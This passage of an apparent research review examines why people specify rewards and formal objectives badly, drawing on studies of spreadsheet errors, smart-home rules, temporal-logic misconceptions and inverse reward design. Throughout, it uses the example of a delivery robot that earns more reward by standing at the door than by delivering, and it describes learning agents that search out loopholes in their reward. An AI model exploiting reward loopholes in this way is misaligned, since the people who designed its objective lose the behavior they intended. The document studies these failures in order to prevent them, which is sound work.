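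Surrogation is hard to separate from self-interest. In Akinyele's *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (2019), 80 people recruited online played the manager of a water treatment plant. Each picked one of nine ways to cut costs, which differed in how much money they saved and how much they harmed water quality. Those who received 20% of the savings averaged 6.98 on the nine-option scale, against 4.56 for those on fixed pay. But the bonus paid people for choosing larger savings, so someone who understood that savings are not the whole goal could have made the same choice. Whether the city council was described as rigid or flexible made no significant difference.

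Few reward designers earn a bonus for a high return, so surrogation (treating a measure as if it were the goal) is more relevant to them if it also happens without pay. The consultancy Roland Berger, in *Making your numbers*, reports secondhand that later research found people fixating on a number even with no incentive attached. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* found that brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also respond more to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategy. This fits with measures being easier to think about than goals, but it doesn't show that anyone confused the two.

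Nobody appears to have tested surrogation in people who write rewards. If it carries over, designers who inherit a reward should trust it more than those who chose their own, and most of the practitioners surveyed by Booth and colleagues had started at least partly from someone else's. The HumanoidBench rewards look like a case of surrogation, because researchers used them to measure progress even though they favored unnatural movement. But most of the practitioners judged their rewards by watching the trained agent, which is decent protection against mistaking a high score for good behavior. Surrogation also explains why people fail to notice a bad reward better than it explains why they write one, as with P25, whose values were wrong before there was any score to trust.

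### Testing the cases that should work

Wason (1960), in *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, asked 29 students to discover a rule that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted. The rule, which they were not told, was any three increasing numbers. They could propose other triples and learn whether each one fitted. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two", tried 8, 10, 12 and similar triples, heard "yes" every time and announced their guess with confidence. Only six students got the rule right without first announcing a wrong one.

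Psychologists long took this as evidence of a bias toward confirming what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that the students were using a positive test strategy, testing cases they expected to fit, and that this is often the best way to find out that one is wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, of which 100 fit the true rule and 100 fit your guess, with 80 in common. Testing a case that fits your guess has a 20% chance of revealing an error, while testing one that doesn't has a chance of 20 in 900, or about 2%. The strategy fails in Wason's task because every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, so no positive test can reveal the mistake.

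A reward designer can easily end up in the same position. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot checks that prompt delivery gets a high return, and it gets 8. Every other prompt delivery they try will look equally good. The reward still fails, because standing at the door, which the designer never intended, gets 10. Scoring more good deliveries cannot reveal this, just as proposing more even numbers could not reveal Wason's rule. To find the flaw, the designer has to score behavior that ought to do badly.

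Klayman and Ha's defense of positive testing also weakens when an optimizer is involved. Not looking for failures is reasonable if they are rare and cases arrive at random. But a learning agent searches for whatever behavior scores best, so it may settle on a loophole that makes up a tiny fraction of all possible behavior. This also makes training an agent and watching it a better test than it might seem, because the agent's search can reveal loopholes to the designer. The test still misses loopholes that the agent didn't find and any that exist only in other settings.

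This explanation also rests on analogy. Hardly any of the practitioners surveyed by Booth and colleagues scored example trajectories, so most were not running even the positive tests. To test it, an experiment would have to record which trajectories people choose to check and whether they expect each one to score well or badly.

### What the test setting never raises

Omissions such as Alice's missing lava penalty are different, because the designer may have reasoned well about everything in front of them.

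Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model of the designer around this kind of omission. Their method, inverse reward design, treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one instead of as its definition. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior in the setting they had in mind:

$$P(\text{written} \mid \text{intended}) \propto e^{\beta J}$$

Here $J$ is the return, under the intended reward, of the behavior that the written reward produces in the test setting. The number $\beta$ is the designer's reliability. At 0 they choose a reward at random, and at high values they nearly always choose the best one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, then converts this model of the designer's choice into the probability of each possible intended reward, given the written one.

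For example, suppose Alice's robot can cross four squares of grass or take a dirt path that is two steps longer, and each extra step costs 1. Alice either dislikes grass, at a cost of 1 per square, or does not mind it. She can write a reward with a grass penalty, which sends the robot along the dirt, or one without, which sends it across the grass. If she dislikes grass, the dirt path costs her 2 and the grass costs her 4. With $\beta$ = 1, she writes the penalty with probability

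$$\frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2} + e^{-4}} \approx 0.88$$

If Alice does not mind grass, the probability that she includes a grass penalty is 0.12. A robot that starts with even odds and finds a grass penalty in its reward should therefore be 88% confident that she dislikes grass. A lava penalty would have made no difference on the test ground, whatever Alice thinks about lava, so its absence leaves the odds that she dislikes lava even. A cautious robot then plans for the worse possibility and goes around the lava. The same caution would make it go around harmless gravel that it had never encountered.

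Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulations, which show what a robot could do with such a model but not whether people write rewards this way. The model assumes that a written reward works where the designer tried it, as do methods that let people design rewards for one environment at a time. The method can therefore make up for a case the designer left out, as Alice did, but it can infer the wrong goal when the designer makes a mistake in adding up rewards, as P25 did. If P25 had tried a layout in which the best policy was to drink forever, the method would have treated the drinking as evidence that P25 wanted it.

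### Faulty reasoning or poor feedback?

People may also reason well enough but have inadequate tools. P23, for example, understood that rewards accumulate, but the software did not help add them up for each layout. In the studies by Ho and colleagues, people assigned return-maximizing learners often struggled to teach the whole task, while people whose learners interpreted feedback as intended taught it easily.

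The best support for this view comes from Knox and Stone, who repeated the grid experiment with one change. Reaching the water now sent the robot back to the start and the run continued, so finishing no longer meant losing future reward. Robots with a discount factor of 0.99 then did about as well as short-sighted ones, and they had learned more about the goal. When the experimenters blocked the usual route after training, 9 of 19 successfully trained robots at 0.99 found another way to the water, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. Knox and Stone argue that algorithm designers should choose a discount factor that suits human reward, rather than expect people to adjust to the algorithm. However, even when the run continued, success dropped sharply with a planning method that concentrated on squares near the robot, as many practical algorithms do.

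Better feedback about behavior is probably not enough, though. In one of the studies by Ho and colleagues, the dogs made no random moves, so people had up to ten days to watch a dog deliberately circle for treats, and they kept rewarding it. But nobody told them that the dog was adding up future rewards, or showed them that circling was worth more than going home. An experiment could separate the explanations by showing half of a group of designers the return of several good and bad trajectories before they submit a reward. If their trouble is arithmetic, seeing the totals should largely fix it. If they think of a reward as a judgment of each state, many will see that the wrong behavior earns more and still be reluctant to lower the number for a state they consider good.

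## What do studies of non-programmers writing and debugging rules show?

Booth and colleagues watched 30 people write rewards. In other experiments, about a thousand people have built spreadsheets, and several hundred have read, written or repaired rules for smart homes. The participants in these other experiments weren't training a learning system, so their errors bear on reward design only by analogy. But like reward designers, they wrote formal instructions whose consequences were hard to see at a glance, and some of the experiments tested tools that might reduce errors.

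### Spreadsheets

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that in 14 laboratory studies, 967 people built spreadsheets alone, and on average 3.9% of the cells were wrong. Programmers do about as well, with errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines in four large collections of code inspections from industry.

These rates sound harmless, but one wrong cell can spoil every result that depends on it. If each of $N$ cells has an independent chance $e$ of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

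$$1 - (1 - e)^N$$

If 3.9% of cells contain errors and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 63% in 25 cells and 98% in 100. Inspectors who spent days on each of 85 spreadsheets from real organizations found errors in 94% of them. Most of these inspections were commercial audits, so the spreadsheets were probably larger and more important than average. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) gives a much lower figure of 24% for 367 audited spreadsheets, but most of the older audits in that total used methods likely to miss more than half of the errors, and some counted only large ones.

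In one spreadsheet experiment, 45% of the errors were faults of logic, 31% were omissions, and 23% were mechanical slips like pointing a formula at the wrong cell. In another, more than half were omissions. That task was to price a wall, and the instructions said that crews of two would work three eight-hour days. Many participants left out one of those three numbers, even though they had the instructions in front of them.

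Experience made little difference. On the same task, 35% of undergraduates' spreadsheets contained errors, compared with 24% of spreadsheets by business students with considerable experience. The experienced group had only 17 people, and the difference was not statistically significant.

People also underestimated how often they made errors. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, asked 35 students who had each built a two-year income forecast how likely they were to have made an error. Their average answer was 18%, but 86% of them had made one. After one class saw these results, Panko asked who thought they were among the few with a correct spreadsheet. Well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

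In a second experiment, 55 students built two spreadsheets each. Panko told about half of them that 80% of earlier students had failed one of the tasks and 40% the other. Seven of the 28 students who received this warning got both spreadsheets right (25%), compared with two of the 27 who didn't receive it (7%). The difference is significant at the 5% level on a one-sided test but not on a two-sided one, so the result is promising but weak. The warning is easy to give, and reward designers could be given a similar one based on the failure rates that Booth and colleagues found.

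The same students estimated their chance of getting any single cell wrong at 12.5% on average. At that rate, the chance of at least one error is 96.5% in a model solution of 25 cells and 99.6% in one of 42 cells. Before starting, however, the students had estimated the chance of an error in a whole spreadsheet at about 49%. They failed to compound small chances, much as P25 failed to add up small rewards over a long walk.

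Checking afterwards helps less than people expect. In nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, inspectors found an average of 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet, but some errors were much harder to find than others. In one experiment with experienced developers, half of the 14 errors were each caught by fewer than 40% of participants, and three were each caught by fewer than 10%. Adding inspectors works well only for errors that each inspector is fairly likely to notice. If three people inspect independently and each has a 60% chance of noticing an error, at least one will catch it 94% of the time, but if each has a 10% chance, that falls to 27%. Omissions are especially hard to spot because there is no faulty cell to look at.

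Many spreadsheet users only look over the results to see if they seem reasonable. Panko considers this largely ineffective, partly because people who find a few errors conclude they are good at finding them, and people who find none conclude there are none. Building a spreadsheet in a group may work better, but the evidence is mixed. Groups of three made errors in 27% of their spreadsheets, compared with 86% for individuals. In an earlier experiment with a different version of the task, pairs did no better than individuals (78% and 79%), and groups of four did only somewhat better (64%).

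### Events and states in household rules

A trigger-action rule specifies what a device or online service should do when something happens, such as turning the lights blue if it starts to rain. Millions of people use services like IFTTT ("if this, then that") to write such rules without programming.

In the rule "if the outdoor brightness falls below level 3, turn on the hall light," the trigger is an event, which happens at a particular moment, in this case dusk. If someone switches the light off at nine, it stays off, because the brightness does not fall below level 3 again that night. Someone who thinks of the trigger as a state, which lasts, will expect the light to come back on because it is still dark.

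Some systems also let users limit a rule to a certain state by adding a "while" clause. A user who wants the light to come on at 10 pm as well as at dusk might add "while the clock is 10 pm." The light will then hardly ever come on, because the rule works only if dusk falls at exactly 10 pm. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) saw participants make both kinds of mistake.

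People can make the same error when writing reward functions. The designer of the delivery robot wanted it to reach the door, which is an event, but rewarded it for being at the door, which is a state, so the robot earns the reward again at every step it stays there. Nobody appears to have tested how often reward designers confuse the two.

*Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) reports two user studies of the distinction. It also separates actions that finish at once (sending an email), actions that take some time (brewing coffee) and actions that last until something reverses them (turning on a light). Participants interpreted the same rules inconsistently and made errors when they wrote rules for a behavior they had been given.

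Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, identified ten classes of bugs, which involve the order in which rules run, their timing, or wrong expectations about the system. They showed 153 people online finished rules, half of which contained one of these bugs, and asked what each rule would do. For most classes, people found it harder to predict a rule's behavior when the bug was present. This suggests that some of these errors come from misreading rules, so someone who checks a rule can make them as easily as the person who wrote it. Changing the wording may not be enough to prevent them, because according to *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, neither "if" nor "when" helps non-programmers understand the timing of triggers.

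Software can prevent some of these errors. Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner, in *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces to End User Error*, checked eight commercial platforms for nine classes of error. Two platforms blocked rules that join two states and rules that join two events, like "if I arrive at work and it turns 9 am," which works only if the user arrives at exactly 9. No platform had a safeguard against any of the other seven classes, although some lacked the features that make certain errors possible. All eight let users write a rule that turns a light on and forget to write one that turns it off.

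Omissions are harder to prevent automatically. Suppose a homeowner writes a rule that turns off the porch light at 11 pm, forgetting to require that everyone be home, and returns after midnight to a dark porch. Software could not detect the omission from the rule alone, because another household might want exactly this rule. Similarly, it could not detect from a reward alone that the designer forgot a lava penalty.

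Rules that are each sensible can also cause problems in combination. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) gives an example in which one rule saves every photo posted on Facebook to a phone, a second posts every new photo on the phone to Instagram, and a third posts every Instagram photo to Facebook, so a single photo circulates forever. The paper's system, EUDebug, warns users about such loops, as well as about contradictory and duplicate actions, and simulates the rules step by step. Fifteen students without programming experience found it useful for most of the problems they met, and said the simulation was essential for understanding some of them. All 15 used the system, so the study can't show how much better they did with it than without it.

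### Repairing rules with and without help

Zhang and colleagues made such a comparison. They recruited 30 participants online in the US, who spent a total of 84 hours repairing rules in a simulated 3D house. Each participant did five tasks in random order. Each task started with rules that were nearly right, and the participant went through a daily routine in the house, saw what went wrong and tried to fix it.

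In one task, a rule was supposed to let more sunlight into a bedroom. It opened the blind whenever the brightness fell below level 1, which also happened when the occupant turned out the light to go to sleep. A good fix is to require that it also be bright outside. Some participants instead added a rule that closed the blind at 10 pm. This does not help someone who turns out the light at 11, because the first rule then opens the blind again.

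Ten participants edited the rules by hand. Another ten used Explicit-Feedback, a tool in which they marked on a timeline when a device should have acted but did not, or acted when it should not have. The last ten used Implicit-Feedback, which inferred those times from what people did in the house. For example, if someone closed a blind within a minute of it opening automatically, the tool counted the opening as a mistake.

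Both tools then searched for changes that would each have corrected at least 30% of these mistakes. A change could add or delete a condition or a whole rule. The tools ranked the changes by a score, which is also a hand-written objective. A change gained 1 point for each mistake it corrected, and lost 1 point for each other action that would no longer happen and 0.25 for each extra action. Zhang and colleagues set the penalty for extra actions low because people in pilot studies often did not mind extra automation and sometimes preferred it.

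Two researchers graded the repairs. Zhang and colleagues chart the results by task, and their text and appendix pin down most of the numbers. Out of ten participants per group, the following numbers fixed the rules completely:

| What went wrong | By hand | Explicit-Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The light comes on even when it is bright | 1 or 2 | 9 |
| The blind opens when it is dark outside | 1 | 5 |
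| The light comes on too late in winter | 5 | 8 |
| The garage door sometimes stays open | 0 | 7 |
| The entrance gate sometimes stays open all night | 2 | 6 |

Overall, people succeeded in 35 of 50 sessions with Explicit-Feedback and in nine or ten of 50 when editing by hand. The improvement with Explicit-Feedback was statistically significant for the first task and the last two. Implicit-Feedback was significantly better than editing by hand only for the first task.

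Implicit-Feedback did badly on the last two tasks because participants did not notice the open door or gate until later, so they could not correct it immediately. The tool proposed a correct fix for the garage door in only five of ten sessions, and in all five it did so because unrelated routines happened to provide the right information. It never proposed a correct fix for the gate.

### What the tools did and did not fix

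In 21 of the 50 sessions done by hand, without help, participants showed confusion about what the "if," "while" and "then" parts of a rule mean, and none of those 21 sessions ended with a complete fix. Zhang and colleagues report in their text that participants with this confusion succeeded in 14 of 23 sessions with Explicit-Feedback and 12 of 20 with Implicit-Feedback.

But their appendix lists those numbers under a different problem, misreading words on the screen. For confusion about rule logic, it gives 4 of 13 and 1 of 8. The appendix is probably right, because its figures for the individual tasks add up to these totals. If so, people who showed this confusion succeeded in about a quarter of their sessions with the tools (5 of 21) instead of about 60%. This is still better than none of 21, but it suggests that the tools helped mostly by removing the need to write rules, so the confusion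 often never came up.

Programming experience did not prevent errors either. It was associated with slightly better results, but the correlation of 0.28 just missed statistical significance. Seven participants editing by hand gave up on the garage door task because they wanted to write a loop that repeatedly checked a sensor, which trigger-action rules do not allow. Six of them had programmed before. A single rule that closed the door when the sensor stopped detecting something would have been enough. Control engineers who write rewards as costs make a similar error by carrying over a convention from a familiar notation.

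The tools also had people review rules instead of writing them, which brought new errors. Some people misread "office" as "outside," or "above" as "below." Participants misread something in at most 3 of the 50 sessions done by hand and in at least 18 of the 50 with each tool. These figures are bounds because the text and the appendix give slightly different counts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people misread rules more easily when they did not write them.

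In 10 of the 100 sessions with the tools, participants rejected every correct fix. One woman thought adding a "while" clause would make the blind open more often, so she rejected a condition that would have kept it closed at night. People who judge AI-written rewards could make the same mistake.

Participants could click on any proposed fix to see what it would have changed in the recorded history. They had learned about this feature in the tutorial, but used it to make a decision in only 9 of the 100 sessions. Showing people a rule's consequences accurately doesn't help much if they choose by reading the rule instead.

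Explicit-Feedback was also slow, at 11 minutes per task against five by hand. The interviewers had to explain the interface in 48 of 50 sessions. They did not help with the tasks, but people working without an interviewer would probably succeed less often. All three groups rated their interface about equally usable, although the group working by hand failed about four times out of five. As with the spreadsheets, people may not notice how badly they are doing.

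### Asking why, testing values and stating goals

A person who edits rules by hand has to guess which one caused a problem. The Whyline, a debugging tool for the beginners' programming environment Alice, lets users ask why something did or did not happen and shows the events that led to it or prevented it. Its developers, Ko and Myers, compared people debugging the same problems with and without it. *The Next Step* (Burnett, Myers and colleagues, 2006) reports that people found bugs in an eighth of the time with the Whyline and that their productivity rose by about 40%. The productivity gain is much smaller because finding bugs is only part of the work. If productivity means work done per hour, the two figures are consistent with people spending about a third of their time looking for bugs when they didn't have the Whyline.

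A Whyline for rewards would have to answer a different kind of question, because no single event explains why the delivery robot stays at the door. It stays because waiting brings more total reward than delivering. To show this, the tool would have to find the behavior that brings more reward than delivering and add up the rewards for both.

Another aid, "What You See Is What You Test," is meant to encourage people to test their spreadsheets. Users check off values that look right, and each cell's color shows how thoroughly they have tested its formula. Burnett and colleagues describe versions that also point to formulas likely to be wrong, but give no effect size. The colors might reduce overconfidence by showing people what they have not yet tested, but users must still recognize wrong values, which Panko's evidence suggests they often fail to do.

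AutoTap lets users state what should always or never be true in their home instead of writing rules. The software translates these statements into temporal logic, a notation that even trained people misread, and writes the rules itself. In a user study, novices made significantly fewer mistakes this way than when they wrote the rules themselves. In a survey of 447 people about similar tools, over 90% wrote an appropriate requirement for some situations, but nobody did for others. People also did not always object to the patterns that the tools flagged as problems.

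### How far the comparison with rewards goes

Smart-home rules and rewards are hard to get right for some of the same reasons. The effects of an error can appear long after its cause, as with the gate problem that nobody noticed until morning. Parts that each look sensible can also interact badly, like the photo rules or the time and collision penalties in a driving reward.

The largest difference is that a learning agent can search for loopholes in its reward, which nothing in a house does with a rule. The faulty blind rule does harm only when somebody happens to turn out the light after dark. An agent rewarded for brightness in the bedroom might learn to leave the lamp on all day. Companies can live with errors in most of their spreadsheets partly because many of those errors matter little. The error rates for spreadsheets and rules may therefore help predict how often people will make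 mistakes in rewards, but they are little help in predicting how much harm each mistake will do.

Zhang and colleagues could also test a proposed fix to a rule against the recorded history, because most of the day would have gone the same way with the new rule. The same test does not work for rewards, because a small change to a reward can change everything the agent does. If the delivery robot's designer lowers the bonus at the door from 1 to 0.7, waiting forever is worth 7 and a delivery is worth 8, so the best policy is now to deliver. The designer could tell from old recordings of the robot standing at the door that this behavior now earns less, but not what the robot would do instead. To find that out, the designer has to calculate the new best policy or train the agent again after every proposed fix.

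## Can trained people read and write formal specifications correctly?

A formal specification states what a system must do in a notation with an exact meaning, so that software can check whether the system does it. Engineers who write these specifications have usually studied logic. Even so, experiments with trained readers and writers give reason to doubt some researchers' argument that objectives written as formal specifications are safer because people can inspect them.

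### Four operators and one sentence

Most of these experiments use linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes traces, meaning sequences of steps in time. It adds four operators to the ordinary "and," "or," "not" and "if":

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always, G x | x holds at every step from now on | The robot always stays off the grass |
| Eventually, F x | x holds at some step, now or later | The robot eventually reaches the door |
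| Next, X x | x holds at the next step | The robot turns left at the next step |
| Until, x U y | y holds at some step, and x holds at every step before it | The robot carries the parcel until it reaches the door |

The logic suits robot planning because software can search for a plan that satisfies a formula. It also suits objectives that depend on the order of events. A reward based only on the robot's current position cannot express "collect the parcel, then deliver it," so some reinforcement learning researchers use formulas to specify what a whole run should look like.

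Suppose an engineer wants to say that a red light is on at exactly one step, not necessarily the first. A common attempt is

$$F(\text{red} \wedge X\,G\,\neg\text{red})$$

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not." In words, at some step the light is on, and from the next step it stays off. A correct formula is

$$\neg\text{red}\;U\;(\text{red} \wedge X\,G\,\neg\text{red})$$

The two formulas disagree on a trace in which the light is on, off, on, and then off forever. The first formula accepts the trace because the third step meets its condition. The second rejects it because the light must be off at every step before the third, and it is on at the first. If the formulas described a doorbell instead of a light, a robot could ring it twice and still satisfy the first formula, which is the wrong one.

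### How often trained people get formulas wrong

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying such errors after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist explained LTL incorrectly and nobody in the audience noticed. In the first of four survey rounds, 90 students in a university logic course wrote questions for one another, which helped uncover difficulties that experts might not think of. The researchers then gave the most revealing questions to 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had used LTL, and 11 students who reasoned aloud as they worked. Participants judged whether a trace satisfied a formula, and translated formulas into English and English into formulas.

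In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) gave similar questions to other students and to people connected with a research symposium on temporal logic. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers in both studies.

| Group | Judging a trace | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students (2022) | at least 12% | 23% | 47% |
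| 29 researchers (2022) | at least 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud (2022) | at least 14% | 24% | 47% |
| 22 UK students (2024) | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 UK students (2024) | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 symposium respondents (2024) | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 embedded systems students, before a lecture (2024) | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students in the same course, after it (2024) | 20% | 39% | 63% |

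The "at least" figures count only answers that showed an identifiable misconception. The rows are not strictly comparable because the questions differed. The symposium respondents may also have rushed, since they at first had 15 minutes during a conference, while the UK students answered the questions as homework after lectures on the topic.

Every group made the most errors when writing formulas, the skill needed to specify an objective. But the gap between reading and writing may be smaller than it looks. Of the formulas written by the 57 students, 18 were wrong only because the student had read the English in a different but reasonable way, and excluding these lowers the students' error rate from 47% to about 41%. Reading is also easier to fake, because someone can translate "red U green" as "red is on until green is on" without knowing what the operator requires.

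### The misconceptions

Greenman and colleagues sorted the errors by the belief that seemed to lie behind them. These were among the most common:

- Leaving out "always." To say that whenever the engine is on, the headlight will be on then or later, people write "engine → F headlight." Without a G in front, this covers only the first step. It was the most common error in writing formulas.
- Treating "until" as satisfied when the awaited event never comes. On this reading, a robot that carries the parcel around forever has carried it until it reached the door. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who reasoned aloud made this mistake when translating into English.
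- Expecting "until" to end the first condition. On this reading, the robot must let go of the parcel at the door, but the formula allows it to keep holding on.
- Putting a condition at the wrong step, for example by writing "x and y" for "x and then y."
- Expecting "eventually" to pick out the first time something happens, as in the wrong formula for the red light. In the 2024 study, 14 people wrote that formula or its equivalent.

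The same errors appeared with two ways of writing LTL and in questions about lights and locomotives, so many of them are probably misconceptions rather than slips. The researchers also made the last error, and Greenman and colleagues found it in a published robotics paper.

Changing the notation can remove some errors. The modeling language Alloy used "after" for LTL's "next" operator, and students wrote things like "red after (not red)," as they would in English. Alloy inserted an "and" without warning and accepted a formula that didn't mean what the students intended. Its maintainers agreed to change the rule so that such a line produces an error message.

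People can also apply correct knowledge in a setting where it no longer holds. Suppose a formula says that whenever a red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. On an endless trace, the light blinks forever once it comes on, but on a trace that ends, it can never come on, because each time it is on it has to come on again two steps later. Seven answers in the 2024 study by Greenman and colleagues missed this, including one from the symposium group. Many reinforcement learning tasks end, so a designer who learned the rules for endless traces could make this error in an objective.

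### Checking what a specification guarantees

Judging one trace is easier than deciding whether every trace that a specification allows is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023, *STL*) tested 62 adults on the harder task, which is closer to what a person does when approving an objective. Participants saw a grid on which a blue team played capture the flag, and a specification in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can also state time limits and numerical values. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

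Formal specifications are hard to read and write correctly. For example, a specification might say that the blue player must eventually reach the flag and eventually be at home. A player who starts at home satisfies the second part immediately and never has to bring the flag back.

Each participant judged 30 specifications, with an average accuracy of 45%. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants did much better on valid specifications than on invalid ones, and they were usually wrong when a specification allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Students in Wason's experiment similarly tested only number triples that they expected to fit.

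The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only cause of their errors.

Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher. The rank correlation was 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in ranks. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were very confident, and about equally so when they were right and when they were wrong. The group was small, and Siu and colleagues point out that such experts do not usually check specifications by hand, but anyone relying on these participants' approval would learn little from how confident they were.

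Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable to people. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

### Teaching with mistakes and choosing between examples

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, turned the catalog of misconceptions into a free online tutor. The tutor creates wrong answers by changing a correct formula in ways that match known misconceptions, so a student's choice points to a particular misunderstanding. For the headlight sentence, it might offer one wrong answer without the "always" and another without the "eventually." The tutor then shows a trace that satisfies either the chosen formula or the correct one, but not both. After at least five wrong answers, it also explains the misconception that best fits the student's record.

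By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. The paper reports no measured learning gain. A later talk, *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), modeled how the chance of a correct answer changes as students answer more questions. Without a comparison group, even a clear improvement would not show that the tutor works better than ordinary practice.

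The evidence is better for asking people to judge examples instead of formulas. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built a tool called PICK for people who ask a language model to write a formula. It collects several candidate formulas and computes traces that some candidates accept and others reject. The user says which traces are acceptable, and the tool discards any candidate that conflicts with the user's judgments twice. The trace in which the red light comes on twice is a useful near miss because anyone who understands the English sentence can reject it.

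In the LTL study, 50 online workers with no assumed knowledge of the logic used PICK on three sentences and got the right formula 56% of the time. In the two earlier studies, trained people wrote correct formulas for these sentences 43% and 44% of the time. The results are only loosely comparable, because the workers chose among three to nine formulas that always included a correct one, while the trained people had to write their own. The workers did significantly better than the trained people only on the red-light sentence.

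Studies with control groups are more convincing. Prasad and colleagues ran two, one on regular expressions, which describe patterns in text such as valid dates, and one on policies about who may use which files or machines. Control participants chose from a list of candidates without seeing examples. The others judged examples, with or without the list in view. Each group had 50 people, and the table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

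| | List only | Examples and list | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four text patterns | 40% | 64% | 70% |
| Three access policies | 44% | 65% | 67% |

One text-pattern problem had no correct candidate, so participants succeeded by rejecting everything. This may have favored those who judged examples, because people who did so in the policy study were two to four times as likely as the control group to reject every candidate, even though one was correct. But without that problem, the averages for text patterns are still 45%, 61% and 71%. Rejecting every candidate also does less harm than accepting a wrong one, because the user knows that something needs fixing.

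The main drawback is the time users spend judging traces. People in the LTL study judged a median of 8 to 13 traces, depending on the sentence. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by choosing traces that each rule out about half of the remaining candidates. With 16 candidates, a user might need four traces instead of up to 15. On requirements from fields like aeronautics and health care, the paper's system was 1.57 times as accurate at translation as earlier systems. For requirements with more than ten candidates, it reduced checking effort by a factor of 2.5 on average.

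The saving makes each judgment more important, because one wrong answer can discard the right formula. A person who judges each trace correctly 90% of the time has only a 66% chance of judging four in a row correctly. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (*Choose, Don't Label*, 2026) consider labeled examples error-prone in general and have users choose between descriptions of behavior instead.

### Does it help that tools can check a formula?

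Software can catch some errors in formal specifications even when people read the formulas poorly. For example, one attempt to say that a blue light alternates on and off was "always (blue and next not blue)," which requires the light to be both on and off at the second step. Software can detect that no trace satisfies this formula. It can also prove that a system meets its specification in every case, including cases that no person would think to test.

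But such a proof shows only that the system matches the formula, and the wrong formula for the red light passes every check of this kind. If the writer's misunderstanding is in both the system and its specification, the tool will find no fault. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) describes a similar problem with specifications that language models write for programs. Faulty code can pass because the specification is too weak to expose the bug or because it contains the same bug.

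When a check fails, the result may be hard to use. *Computer Says No* (Wickström, 2025) criticizes testing tools for often reporting only "false," perhaps with a trace, and leaving people to work out by eye what went wrong.

Better language models will probably write better formulas, but a person still has to decide what the formula should mean. Prasad and colleagues give the example of a pattern that matches the countries of North America. Whether it should include the Caribbean depends on what the user wants. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) also argues that checking a specification against people's intentions cannot be fully automated.

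Formal objectives are therefore safer mainly when software uses their exact meaning to show people which behaviors those objectives allow. Similarly, a tool for rewards could find two trajectories that candidate rewards rank differently and ask the designer which is better. In one, for example, the delivery robot might hand over the parcel, and in the other it might wait at the door. The designer could answer without looking at the reward values.

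## What has requirements engineering learned about human error?

The experiments on temporal logic started from an English description of what the system should do. Such descriptions come from requirements engineering, the part of software development in which people find out what a system's owners and users want, write it down and check it with them. A requirement is one statement of what the system must do, such as "the robot shall deliver each parcel within 30 minutes."

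Requirements engineers and reward designers both have to state someone's wishes completely enough for others to act on them. But unlike a programmer, who can ask about a strange requirement, a learning agent just maximizes its reward.

### Faults and how researchers count them

*A systematic literature review to identify and classify software requirement errors* (Walia and Carver, 2009) distinguishes errors, faults and failures. An error is a flaw in someone's thinking, a fault is the resulting defect in the document, and a failure is behavior that differs from what users expected. One error can cause several faults, and some faults never cause a failure. Alice's missing lava penalty was a fault as soon as she wrote her reward, but it caused no failure until the robot reached lava.

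Four common kinds of fault might look like this in the requirements for a delivery robot:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | Nothing says what the robot should do if nobody answers the door |
| Ambiguity | "The robot shall deliver parcels quickly" |
| Wrong fact | The document gives the robot's top speed as 20 km/h, but it is 6 km/h |
| Inconsistency | One page tells the robot to leave parcels outside, and another forbids it |

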